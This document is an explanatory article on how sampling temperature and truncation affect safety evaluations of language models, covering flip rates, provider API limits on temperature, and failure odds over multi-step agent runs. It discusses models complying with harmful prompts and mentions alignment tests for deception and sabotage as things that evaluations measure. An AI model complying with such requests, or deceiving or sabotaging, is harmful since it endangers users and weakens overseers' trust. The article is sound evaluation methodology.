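# Sampling Temperature in Language-Model Evaluation: Does Testing at T=1.0 Reveal Failures That Lower Settings Hide?

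## What temperature does and what the claim about T=1.0 says

Sampling temperature (T) controls how much randomness goes into the text a language model produces. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the temperature determines how closely the choice follows those probabilities. At T=0 the software always takes the most likely option, and at T=1.0 it draws at random according to the model's probabilities. Evaluators have to choose a temperature, and many benchmarks run at T=0, while many alignment tests and most commercial interfaces to frontier models run at T=1.0.

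The choice of temperature matters for safety testing because a model might refuse a dangerous request nineteen times out of twenty, and a test that always takes the most likely answer could then miss the failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, raised the temperature to expose failures that ordinary testing misses, borrowing the idea from reliability engineers, who heat electronic parts to make them fail sooner. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, went further and argued that deterministic runs systematically underestimate rare but dangerous outputs. Whether this is right depends on what temperature does to the probabilities and on which of several claims is meant.

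### From scores to tokens

Language models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for each one, its logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and temperature enters at this point:

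$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a user has asked for something harmful and the model (unrealistically) has only three tokens to start its response with: "Sorry" (logit 3), "Sure" (logit 0) and "purple" (logit −4). At T=1.0 the exponentials of these logits are about 20.1, 1 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 21.1, gives the row for T=1.0 below.

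| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "purple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.75% | 0.25% | under 0.0001% |
| 1.0 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.09% |
| 1.5 | 87.4% | 11.8% | 0.8% |

Temperature changes how much more likely one token is than another, but not their order. If "Sorry" is 20 times as likely as "Sure" at T=1.0, it is about 400 times as likely at T=0.5 and about 7 times as likely at T=1.5. If "Sure" always led to a harmful answer, a tester would see that answer about once in 21 attempts at T=1.0, once in 400 at T=0.5 and never at T=0.

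The formula has no value at T=0, since it would divide by zero. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that software usually treats this setting as a special case and switches to greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest probability. The software appends each chosen token to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next one, so a different first word can lead to a completely different response. Because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, its response need not be the most probable one as a whole, or a typical one.

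Above T=0, the draw depends on a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Hydari and Iqbal describe the draw as a lookup in which the tokens' probabilities are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, and the number drawn selects the token whose stretch contains it. In the example at T=1.0, "Sorry" covers the line up to 0.952 and "Sure" runs from there to 0.999, so a draw of 0.97 gives "Sure". At T=0.5, the same draw gives "Sorry". A tester can repeat a run by fixing the seed, but that run may not be typical, so estimating how often something happens takes several seeds. Greedy decoding makes no draw, but repeated runs at T=0 can still differ slightly because of hardware and arithmetic.

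Setting T=1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged because it divides the logits by one. Any other value changes the probabilities, unless all tokens are equally likely. Training also uses the T=1.0 probabilities. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) defines the training loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, with no temperature adjustment.

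Temperature flattens the distribution only when it is set above 1.0. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who label data with language models, makes a common mistake when it gives T=1 as its example of a high temperature that flattens the distribution. Output is more varied at T=1 than at T=0.3 because T=0.3 sharpens the distribution.

### Truncation

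A reported temperature of 1.0 doesn't guarantee that the output follows the model's probabilities, because most software can also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p as nucleus sampling. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring top-p, which is that a fixed k lets in gibberish when the model is nearly certain and cuts off good options when many tokens are plausible.

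Truncation can matter more than temperature. In the example at T=1.0, adding top-p with p=0.95, a common value, makes the model refuse every time. "Sorry" alone has a probability of 95.2%, which meets the threshold, so the software discards "Sure". A tester who reported "T=1.0" would in effect have run greedy decoding at that step. Hewitt and colleagues criticized the same effect in ordinary text. GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 deletes every other continuation.

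The effect of temperature also depends on whether it is applied before or after truncation. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that the widely used inference libraries HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature before truncation, while Llama.cpp does the reverse. With temperature first, top-p at 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens per step at T=1 and about 90,000 at T=2. The set of tokens kept doesn't change with temperature if truncation comes first. Model makers' recommended settings often combine all of these controls. *DoubtLess* (2026) lists Qwen3's recommended settings for its reasoning mode as a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95, which together produce a distribution far from the model's unmodified one.

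### How a safety test is scored

A typical safety test sends the model a harmful prompt, then passes the prompt and response to a judge model, which assigns a label. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) used three labels: refuse, partial and comply. He ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each. He switched off top-p and top-k, so his T=1.0 runs sampled from the models' own probabilities.

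The labels reflect an underlying failure probability, the chance that one response to a given prompt at a given temperature is a failure. Nobody observes this probability directly. Broadwater treats each response as a weighted coin toss and estimates the weight by sampling the same prompt many times. Single-shot evaluation scores only one response per prompt.

Studies in this literature often report a mean failure rate and a flip rate. The mean failure rate, which many safety papers call the attack success rate, is the failure probability averaged over all prompts in the test. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label differs between repeated runs. A prompt that fails every time adds as much as possible to the mean failure rate and nothing to the flip rate. The flip rate also depends on how many labels the judge uses. Larsen's flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, pooled over temperatures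 and seeds, and 11.4% when he counted partial answers as refusals.

The definition of failure can change the failure rate just as much. Broadwater's main measure counts any response that isn't both safe and coherent as a failure. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B at T=0, about 1.3% of responses were failures when only harmful content counted, and 7.8% when failing to refuse and incoherence counted as well. Incoherence can also occur at low temperatures. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often repeat the same text under greedy or low-temperature decoding. A safety score that counts such loops as failures partly measures coherence as well as safety.

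### Three claims in one

The statement that T=1.0 reveals hidden failures can mean any of the following:

- T=1.0 raises the mean failure rate.
- T=1.0 makes more prompts fail at least some of the time.
- T=1.0 matches the conditions that users meet.

These are the rate claim, the spread claim and the realism claim, and each needs its own evidence. The spread claim can be true even when the rate claim is false. In a hypothetical test of 100 prompts at T=0, five fail every time and the rest never fail, so the mean failure rate is 5%. At T=1.0, those five fail half the time and another 25 fail one time in ten. The mean is still 5%, but the number of prompts that can produce a failure has risen from 5 to 30, a change that a tester who looked only at the average would miss.

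Larsen's data show a similar pattern. Averaged over his four models, the flip rate across seeds rose from 7.8% at T=0 to 19.4% at T=1.0, while the share of responses that fully complied was lowest at T=1.0, at 3.0%. So the labels became less stable while the average, if anything, improved. Larsen suspects that some of the T=1.0 responses were too incoherent to count as compliance, which would make the improvement less reassuring. The rise in flips only indirectly supports the spread claim, since some flips are between refusals and partial answers, and others come from prompts that usually get an answer and occasionally a refusal.

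The realism claim is about deployment, so counting failures can't test it. If a product runs at T=1.0, then T=1.0 is the setting to test, even if it produces fewer failures than T=0. A failure that appears only at 1.0 matters much less for a product that runs at 0.2. Deployment temperature varies by provider, and some providers don't let users change it. Broadwater's study supports testing under repeated sampling but does not make the realism claim. He used T=1.0 as an extreme for calibration and capped his main comparison at 0.8 to stay closer to what he took to be common deployment settings.

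Published arguments also tend to rely on comparisons in which several things change at once. Joshi and colleagues compare a single deterministic run with many samples over many rewordings of a prompt. Any failures in those samples might come from the temperature, the rewording or the number of attempts. A fair test of the rate or spread claim varies only the temperature and keeps the prompts and the number of runs fixed.

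### Real probability and stray tokens

A failure that appears only at T=1.0 can have two different causes. In the example, "Sure" has a probability of 4.7%. A harmful answer that starts with that word reflects behavior the model has learned, and a user who asks often enough will get it. "Purple" has a probability of 0.09% and makes no sense as a reply. If the model samples it and the response then becomes incoherent, the failure is mostly a result of sampling.

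Hewitt and colleagues formalise this distinction by modelling a language model's distribution as a mixture, $\lambda P^* + (1-\lambda)Q$, where $P^*$ is the true distribution of language and $Q$ is close to uniform over the whole vocabulary. The mixture includes $Q$ because the training loss is enormous when a word appears that the model assigned almost no probability, so the model learns to keep a little probability on every word. With $\lambda$ at 0.8 and a vocabulary of 50,000, a senseless token has a probability of only about 4 in a million, but together such tokens can hold up to 20% of the probability. Hewitt and colleagues call the mixture an idealisation, and no one can observe $P^*$ to check where the line between sensible and senseless tokens falls for a real prompt.

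Small chances also accumulate over a long response. If every step of a 1,000-token response carried the example's 0.09% risk at T=1.0, the chance of at least one stray token would be about 58%. That chance would be under 0.1% at T=0.5 and close to 100% at T=1.5.

Unlikely tokens seem to cause less trouble at T=1.0 in newer models. Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that unmodified sampling from GPT-2 gave incoherent text, and they blamed the tail of unlikely tokens. Roush and colleagues got very different results when they tested 29 recent open models. Coding agents built on Qwen3.5-9B resolved 46% of 50 software issues at T=1.0 with no truncation, the same share as with top-p at 0.9. At T=1.5 they resolved none with either setting. These tests measured coding and not refusals, but they make it less likely that stray tokens explain most of what a safety tester sees at T=1.0 with a current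 model, though there is good reason to suspect stray tokens at temperatures above 1.0.

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 continuations at each token of math responses from seven small models to estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer. They then identified the tokens at which that chance dropped sharply. Depending on the model, between 38% and 82% of these tokens were the greedy choice, so T=0 would have picked the same token at that point. Only six were drawn when the model was nearly certain of a different token. That low count is weaker evidence than it seems, because six of the seven models ran at temperatures of 0.6 or 0.7 and only Gemma-3-4B ran at 1.0.

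Rerunning a failed prompt with truncation is a poor way to tell the two causes apart, because top-p at 0.95 removed both "Sure" and "purple" in the example. The probability the model gave to the token where the response started to go wrong is a better guide, if the interface exposes it.

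## Which temperatures evaluators use and which providers allow

Most benchmarks run at T=0, or greedy decoding, because the model then gives nearly the same answers every time. Other teams can therefore check the score, and one response per prompt is enough to produce it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced the HELM benchmark suite, which uses T=0 for most of its tasks. HELM's version of AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark based on the risks named in regulations and company policies, also uses T=0. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which compares automated methods of getting harmful answers out of models, uses greedy decoding too.

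*TrustLLM* (2024), a benchmark of trustworthiness, uses T=0 when the model has to pick a label and T=1 when it writes freely. The stated reason for using T=1 is that more varied output gives the worst cases a better chance to appear, which is close to the spread claim.

Evaluators often rely on their software's default temperature. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source package from the research group EleutherAI, decodes greedily (T=0) unless a task specifies otherwise. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute, uses the model provider's default unless the evaluator sets a temperature. Two teams using different software could therefore test the same model at T=0 and T=1.0 without either team choosing a temperature.

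### What "default settings" means

In alignment tests, evaluators put a model into a scenario to see whether it deceives, sabotages or breaks rules. These tests are supposed to predict what a deployed model will do, so there is more reason to run them at the provider's default temperature than there is for most benchmarks. Developers also use default settings for capability tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported benchmark scores at default sampling settings, averaged over five trials.

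"Default settings" is an incomplete description because defaults change. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), a log of changes to its developer tools, lists two such changes in 2025. One, in February, raised the default temperature for new prompts in the Console, a website where developers try out prompts, from 0 to 1. The default was already 1 in the API, which programs use to send prompts to a model. Before the change, a tester who drafted a scenario in the Console and then ran it through the API would have switched from greedy decoding to sampling without changing any settings.

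In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the API's default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models. Evaluators who ran tests in April and June could both accurately report "default settings, T=1.0", even though their tests may have sampled from different sets of tokens. An evaluation report should give the temperature and top-p values, the test date, and the number of responses per scenario.

### Which temperatures the APIs accept

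Until recently, testers could change a model's default temperature, but the large American providers have removed that option from most of their new models. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), OpenAI's developer guides *Using GPT-5.2* and *Using GPT-6*, and documentation from Google.

| Model | What happens to a temperature other than the default |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The API accepts it |
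| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | The API returns an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The API can return an error |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | The API returns an error |
| GPT-5.2 | The API accepts it only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | The API doesn't support it |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The API supports it only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The API ignores it |

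Anthropic tightened its sampling rules in stages. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, accepted a temperature or a top-p value but not both in the same request, and Anthropic applied the same rule to Sonnet 4.5. Testers could still sample from these models' own probabilities by setting top-p to 1 and leaving the temperature unset, provided nothing else truncated the distribution. However, they could no longer set T=0.5 and explicitly turn top-p off in the same request.

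The outright ban began with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It covers temperature, top-p and top-k, and Anthropic has kept it for later models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, the restrictions on Opus 5 also apply to Fable 5. In the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave out all three parameters for Fable 5.2, which was released in November 2026. Anthropic also removed the parameters from the standard request methods of its Python library in August 2026, so a tester who upgrades the library may have trouble setting a temperature even on an older model that accepts one.

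OpenAI lets developers set the temperature only when reasoning effort, which controls how much working the model writes before it answers, is "none". GPT-5.2 defaulted to "none", so developers could set a temperature without changing the effort. GPT-6.1 Terra defaults to medium effort, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, has no "none" setting. Some older models accept the temperature parameter as long as it has no effect. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that GPT-5 nano accepted a temperature of 1 and returned an error at 0.1.

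Google's developer guide for Gemini 3 recommended keeping the temperature at 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance. Google has ignored the parameter on Gemini 3.6 Flash since releasing that model in July 2026, and it says future generations will return an error. For more predictable output, it suggests writing explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that precedes a user's prompt. This doesn't help someone studying temperature, because it changes the prompt.

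DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, recommends different temperatures for different tasks. As of January 2026, DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* gave a default of 1.0 but recommended 0.0 for coding and mathematics, 1.3 for general conversation and 1.5 for creative writing. A test at T=1.0 is therefore below the temperature of a chatbot that follows this advice. In the three-token example from the previous section, "Sure" comes up about once in 21 attempts at T=1.0 and about once in 11 at T=1.3. A coding assistant built on the same model should be tested at T=0.

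### Comparisons that outsiders cannot run

Outside evaluators often can't test the rate claim or the spread claim on current frontier models. Both claims compare T=1.0 with a lower temperature, which the public APIs for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash don't allow. The developers may be able to change the temperature internally, but anyone else would have to rely on their results.

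The realism claim is easier to settle for these models. If every customer of an API gets T=1.0, a test at T=1.0 matches the temperature they use. The worry that low settings hide failures still applies to open-weight models, older closed models, and newer closed models with reasoning switched off.

Open-weight models can be run at any temperature, but the ones Larsen compared were small. It is uncertain how far such results carry over to much larger closed models, and the API restrictions make this hard to test.

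Providers are retiring older closed models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and it plans to retire Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Researchers can apply to Anthropic for continued access to retired models, which may be the best remaining way for outsiders to compare temperatures on a large Claude model.

Switching reasoning off in only one run confounds a temperature comparison. If a tester runs GPT-6.1 Terra at T=0 with no reasoning, then at the default temperature with medium reasoning, and finds more failures in the first run, the cause could be the temperature or the missing reasoning. Keeping reasoning off in both runs makes the comparison fair, but the result applies to a mode that many customers don't use.

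When reasoning is on, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters as well as temperature. Log-probabilities show the probability the model assigned to each token it chose and to a few of the alternatives. Removing them rules out a possible workaround, because a tester could use them to work out how a lower temperature would have changed the choice at a given step, and to check whether a bad response began with a likely token or an unlikely one.

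### Settings that have no effect

An API that ignores the temperature parameter is more likely to produce a false result than one that returns an error, because the tester can see the error. If evaluation software sends T=0 to Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model samples at its fixed default while the log records T=0. Sweeping the temperature from 0 to 1 on this model would show no effect, which a careless reader could mistake for evidence that temperature doesn't matter for safety.

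OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, also ignores temperature settings for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The same settings sent directly to Anthropic return an error.

Testers can catch most of these cases by sending one open-ended prompt several times at a nominal T=0. If the answers differ as much as they do at T=1.0, the setting probably had no effect. Small differences are weak evidence of this, since greedy runs can vary too.

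Fixed temperatures also make scores from different years harder to compare. A benchmark that tested last year's models at T=0 has to test many of this year's at T=1.0. Larsen found labels less stable at T=1.0, so a newer model's single-shot score may also be noisier than an older model's. Rerunning the older models at T=1.0 removes the mismatch, if they are still available.

### Truncation at a nominal 1.0

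Even where a provider allows only T=1.0, the output may not follow the model's own probabilities. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page lists a default temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, none of which customers can change. As in the earlier example, that top-p rules out "Sure" as the first word whenever "Sorry" has a probability of at least 95%. A failure could still begin later in the response, at a step where the probabilities are more evenly spread.

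Anthropic's truncation is much milder, but it still cuts into the range where rare failures lie. If "Sorry" has a probability of 99.5% on a prompt and "Sure" has 0.5%, the old default threshold of 0.999 keeps both words, and one response in 200 begins with "Sure". The new default of 0.99 removes "Sure", because "Sorry" alone meets the threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to get better answers and fewer tool errors, and told developers they could restore 0.999 themselves, but they can't do so on models that now reject non-default values.

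Whether this truncation hides anything important depends on who can turn it off. If nobody can, neither users nor testers can get the deleted first words, and a test through the API represents the product fairly. It represents the model less completely, which matters if the provider later changes the default or runs the model elsewhere with different settings. On an older model that accepts custom values, a user can set top-p to 1 and restore the deleted words, so a safety test at the default could miss failures that a determined user would find.

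Watermarking may also affect the output. Anthropic puts a hidden statistical mark in the text of several models, including Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1. On Sonnet 4.6, text may lack the mark if the request sets a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, which suggests that the mark depends on how the software samples. Text watermarks commonly work by steering the choice of tokens. Some schemes preserve the model's probabilities on average, and others shift them slightly. Watermarking seems unlikely to affect refusals much, but an evaluator who compares Sonnet 4.6 at its default temperature and a lower one may also be comparing marked and unmarked text.

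## What probability theory says about hidden failures

Outside testers can't vary the temperature on most new American models, but probability theory predicts part of what they would find if they could. In the simplest useful mathematical model, a response is one choice between refusing and complying, and complying is the failure.

At T=1.0 the model complies with probability $p$, so the odds of complying are $p/(1-p)$. By the softmax formula, these odds equal $\exp(z_c - z_r)$, where $z_c$ and $z_r$ are the logits for complying and refusing. Temperature divides both logits by $T$, which raises the odds to the power $1/T$. Converting the new odds back into a probability gives the failure probability at temperature $T$:

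$$p_T = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/T}}$$

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a model that copies strings of zeros and ones, where each step also has two options.

If a prompt has a failure probability of p=0.05 at T=1.0, the odds against failure are 19 to 1. At T=0.7 the odds lengthen to about 67 to 1, so the failure probability falls to about 1.5%, and at T=0 the model always refuses. For a prompt with p=0.60, the failure probability rises to 64% at T=0.7 and 100% at T=0. Lowering the temperature therefore hides failures that happen less than half the time at T=1.0 and exaggerates those that happen more than half the time.

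### A test of 100 prompts

Suppose a test has 90 prompts with p=0.05 and 10 with p=0.60. The formula gives these failure probabilities:

| Temperature | Each p=0.05 prompt | Each p=0.60 prompt | Mean failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.005% | 79.4% | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 69.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 64.1% | 7.7% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| 1.3 | 9.4% | 57.7% | 14.2% |

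The mean failure rate is almost the same at T=0 and T=1.0, and lower in between. A tester who compared only T=0 and T=1.0 would conclude that temperature hardly matters, while one who compared T=0 and T=0.7 would think a little randomness makes the model safer.

If p is a prompt's probability of failure at T=1.0, the mean failure rate is the average of p at T=1.0 and the share of prompts with p above one half at T=0. If no prompt fails more than half the time, greedy decoding gives a rate of zero, so the claim that T=1.0 raises the failure rate is true. The claim can be false if many prompts fail more often than that. Moving two prompts from the 0.05 group to the 0.60 group gives 11.6% at T=1.0 and 12% at T=0. Whether T=1.0 raises the failure rate therefore depends partly on how likely the prompts are to cause failures. Two careful studies of one model could disagree because one used plain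 requests and the other used strong jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

The claim that failures spread across more prompts at higher temperatures is much better supported. All 100 prompts can fail at T=1.0, but only 10 can at T=0. At T=0.3 all 100 can still fail, but the 90 that cannot fail at T=0 would each do so only about once in 18,000 attempts. A tester who ran the whole test ten times at each temperature would expect to see about 46 different prompts fail at T=1.0, 22 at T=0.7, and 10 at T=0.3 or below.

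Testing at T=1.0 loses much of this advantage if each prompt is sampled only once. It would find failures on about six of the ten worst prompts and four or five of the other 90, so it would miss about four prompts that fail every time under greedy decoding. Testing at T=1.0 reveals more failing prompts than testing at T=0 only if the tester repeats each prompt, and rarer failures need more repeats.

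### How measured curves differ from the formula

The formula's predictions can be compared with measured curves for correct answers, but not for refusals. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how the chance of answering each question correctly changes with temperature. They ran four open models on coding problems, mathematics problems and questions about what story characters believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2.

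Nearly every question followed one of two curves. On some, the model was certain to succeed at T=0, and its chance of success declined toward zero as the temperature rose. On others, it was certain to fail at T=0, and its chance of success rose to a single peak and then fell. The lowest temperature sampled was 0.075, so the values at T=0 are inferred from the fact that a deterministic model either always solves a question or never does.

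The two-outcome formula matches these curves at low temperatures but not at high ones, where it predicts that a rare outcome's probability will keep rising toward 50%. At T=3, a real model can produce many kinds of nonsense, so correct answers become rare again. A harmful answer has to be coherent to be useful, so its probability should also rise and then fall. This fits Larsen's explanation for his low compliance figure at T=1.0.

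Orly and colleagues also found a common group of questions that the model got wrong at T=0 but solved fairly often at only slightly higher temperatures. A little randomness was enough to move the model off a wrong greedy path. The formula behaves similarly when the two options are nearly tied. With p=0.49, the failure probability is zero at T=0 and already 40% at T=0.1. For prompts like this, almost any temperature above zero reveals the failure, and T=1.0 adds little.

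The peak came at different temperatures for different questions. Harder questions had a narrower range of temperatures that gave at least half the peak success rate, although the range shrank slowly, with the logarithm of the number of attempts needed. If rare harmful answers behave like rare correct ones, the temperature most likely to produce them will vary from prompt to prompt, and there is no reason to expect it to be exactly 1.0.

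### Tokens and whole responses

The formula also assumes that one token determines the outcome, but a response contains many. Suppose a model starts with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (probability 0.4). Ten equally likely continuations follow A, so each response that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. Only one continuation follows B, so that response has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a response less than a sixth as likely as the one that starts with B. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the same point about machine translation.

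*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) calls the ordinary use of temperature local annealing, because it rescales each token's probability separately. The alternative, global annealing, raises the probability of each complete response to the power $1/T$ and then rescales, so that all the responses together sum to one. In the example, the two methods move in opposite directions:

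| Temperature | Chance of starting with A, token by token | Chance of starting with A, whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 18% |
| Close to 0 | Close to 100% | Close to 0% |

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) show that ordinary low-temperature sampling differs from the whole-response method, though they say people often mistakenly treat the two as equivalent. Ordinary sampling adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token and then applies the power, while the whole-response method applies the power first and then adds. At T=0.5 the power is 2. A leads to ten responses with probability 0.06 each, so it gets a weight of (10 × 0.06)² = 0.36 under ordinary sampling and 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 under the whole-response method. B leads to one response with probability 0.4, so it gets 0.4² = 0.16 under both.

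*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the general rule that whole-response sharpening, compared with ordinary temperature, favours tokens after which only a few continuations are likely. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the two methods are the same at the last token of a response, which has no continuation.

So the harmful response could be the most likely one and still never appear at T=0. If A begins ten differently worded refusals and B begins one fixed harmful answer, greedy decoding always refuses. Evaluators can't easily fix this by searching for the most likely response. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* notes that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. APIs offer only token-by-token temperature.

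Lowering the temperature can hide a failure that occurs in most responses at T=1.0 if those responses begin with many different words. Suppose a model should refuse a prompt but complies 60% of the time at T=1.0. Its compliant responses open with ten different words, each with a probability of 6%, while its refusals all open with "Sorry", which has a probability of 40%. The failure rate falls to about 18% at T=0.5. At T=0, greedy decoding always picks "Sorry", so the model never fails, whereas the two-outcome formula predicts that it always fails when p=0.60.

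These cases make it risky to apply the formula to a failure rate measured by sampling. The formula is exact if one token decides between refusing and complying and each outcome has only one possible token. Harmful answers probably vary more in wording than refusals do. If they vary in the first word, greedy decoding could hide more failures than the formula suggests, but variation later in the answer doesn't affect the choice of the first word.

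### Failures over many steps

An agent works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results, and each step is another chance to do something harmful. If every step has the same failure probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $H$ steps is

$$1-(1-q)^H$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step (q=0.01) at T=1.0, a 50-step run has a 39.5% chance of at least one failure. At T=0.5, q falls to about 1 in 9,800 under the two-outcome formula, and the run's chance of failure falls to about 0.5%. The agent would need about 4,900 steps at T=0.5 to match the risk of 50 steps at T=1.0. A tester who ran this agent 20 times at each temperature would probably see several failures at T=1.0 and none at T=0.5.

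The gap is that large only if the risk is spread thinly over the steps. Suppose 49 of the steps are safe and one, perhaps the moment when the agent finds a password, has a 39.5% chance of failure. The run's risk at T=1.0 is the same as before, but at T=0.5 it falls only to 30%. Ko and colleagues found sharp drops at single tokens in mathematics, which gives some reason to expect concentrated risk. If harmful actions also depend on a few decisions, lowering the temperature hides much less than the constant-q calculation suggests. If the failure probability at the decisive step is above one half, lowering the temperature makes the run more likely to fail.

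Independence between steps is also a strong assumption. Without it, the average risk per step gives only loose limits on the risk for the run. Veličković and colleagues use Boole's inequality, which holds for any kind of dependence, to show that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances at each step. For 50 steps at 1% each, this upper limit is 50%. The lower limit is 1%, which occurs when one run in 100 fails at every step and the rest never fail.

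The gap between temperatures narrows when some tasks are riskier than others. If half the tasks carry no risk at T=1.0 and the other half carry a 2% risk per step, the average risk per step is still 1%. At T=1.0, 31.8% of 50-step runs then contain a failure, compared with 39.5% when every task carries the same risk. At T=0.5, the share is about 1%, twice the figure for identical tasks.

Real models break the assumption of constant risk. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more than 50% likely to have made a mistake by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance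 of a mistake would not have passed 50% until turn 69.

Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversation history to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors a model saw in its own past answers, the more it made at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, while models that reasoned before answering mostly avoided it. This effect adds errors to runs that already contain some, so it doesn't by itself change the chance of at least one failure. That chance depends on the risk at each step of a run that has had no failures so far. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so this risk rose too. Applying the formula to results from short tasks could therefore underestimate an agent's risk on long ones. These errors were in arithmetic, and harmful actions may not follow the same pattern.

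Evidence from longer tasks is harder to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR found that they were a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on.

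Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the same data could come from tasks that each have a constant risk but differ in difficulty. Agents tend to fail early on the hard tasks, so the runs still going are mostly on easy ones, and the average risk falls even though no task gets safer as it goes on. Separating the two explanations takes repeated runs of the same task. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no model for which they clearly supported a declining risk. For five frontier models in one release of the data, the runs were evidence against a decline. The result for a later release depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and both results rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

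Zhao also warns that runs launched together may not be independent, and gives near-deterministic decoding as one possible cause. Ten nearly identical runs at a low temperature provide much less information than ten varied ones, so an evaluator who treats the nearly identical runs as independent will be too confident in the result.

### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Evaluators often lower the temperature to get steadier scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature. He treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible prompts. The variance of a single score then has two parts:

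$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the failure probability of prompt $i$. The first term is the variance between prompts, which arises because some prompts are riskier than others. The second is the variance within prompts, which arises because the same prompt can give different results on different runs.

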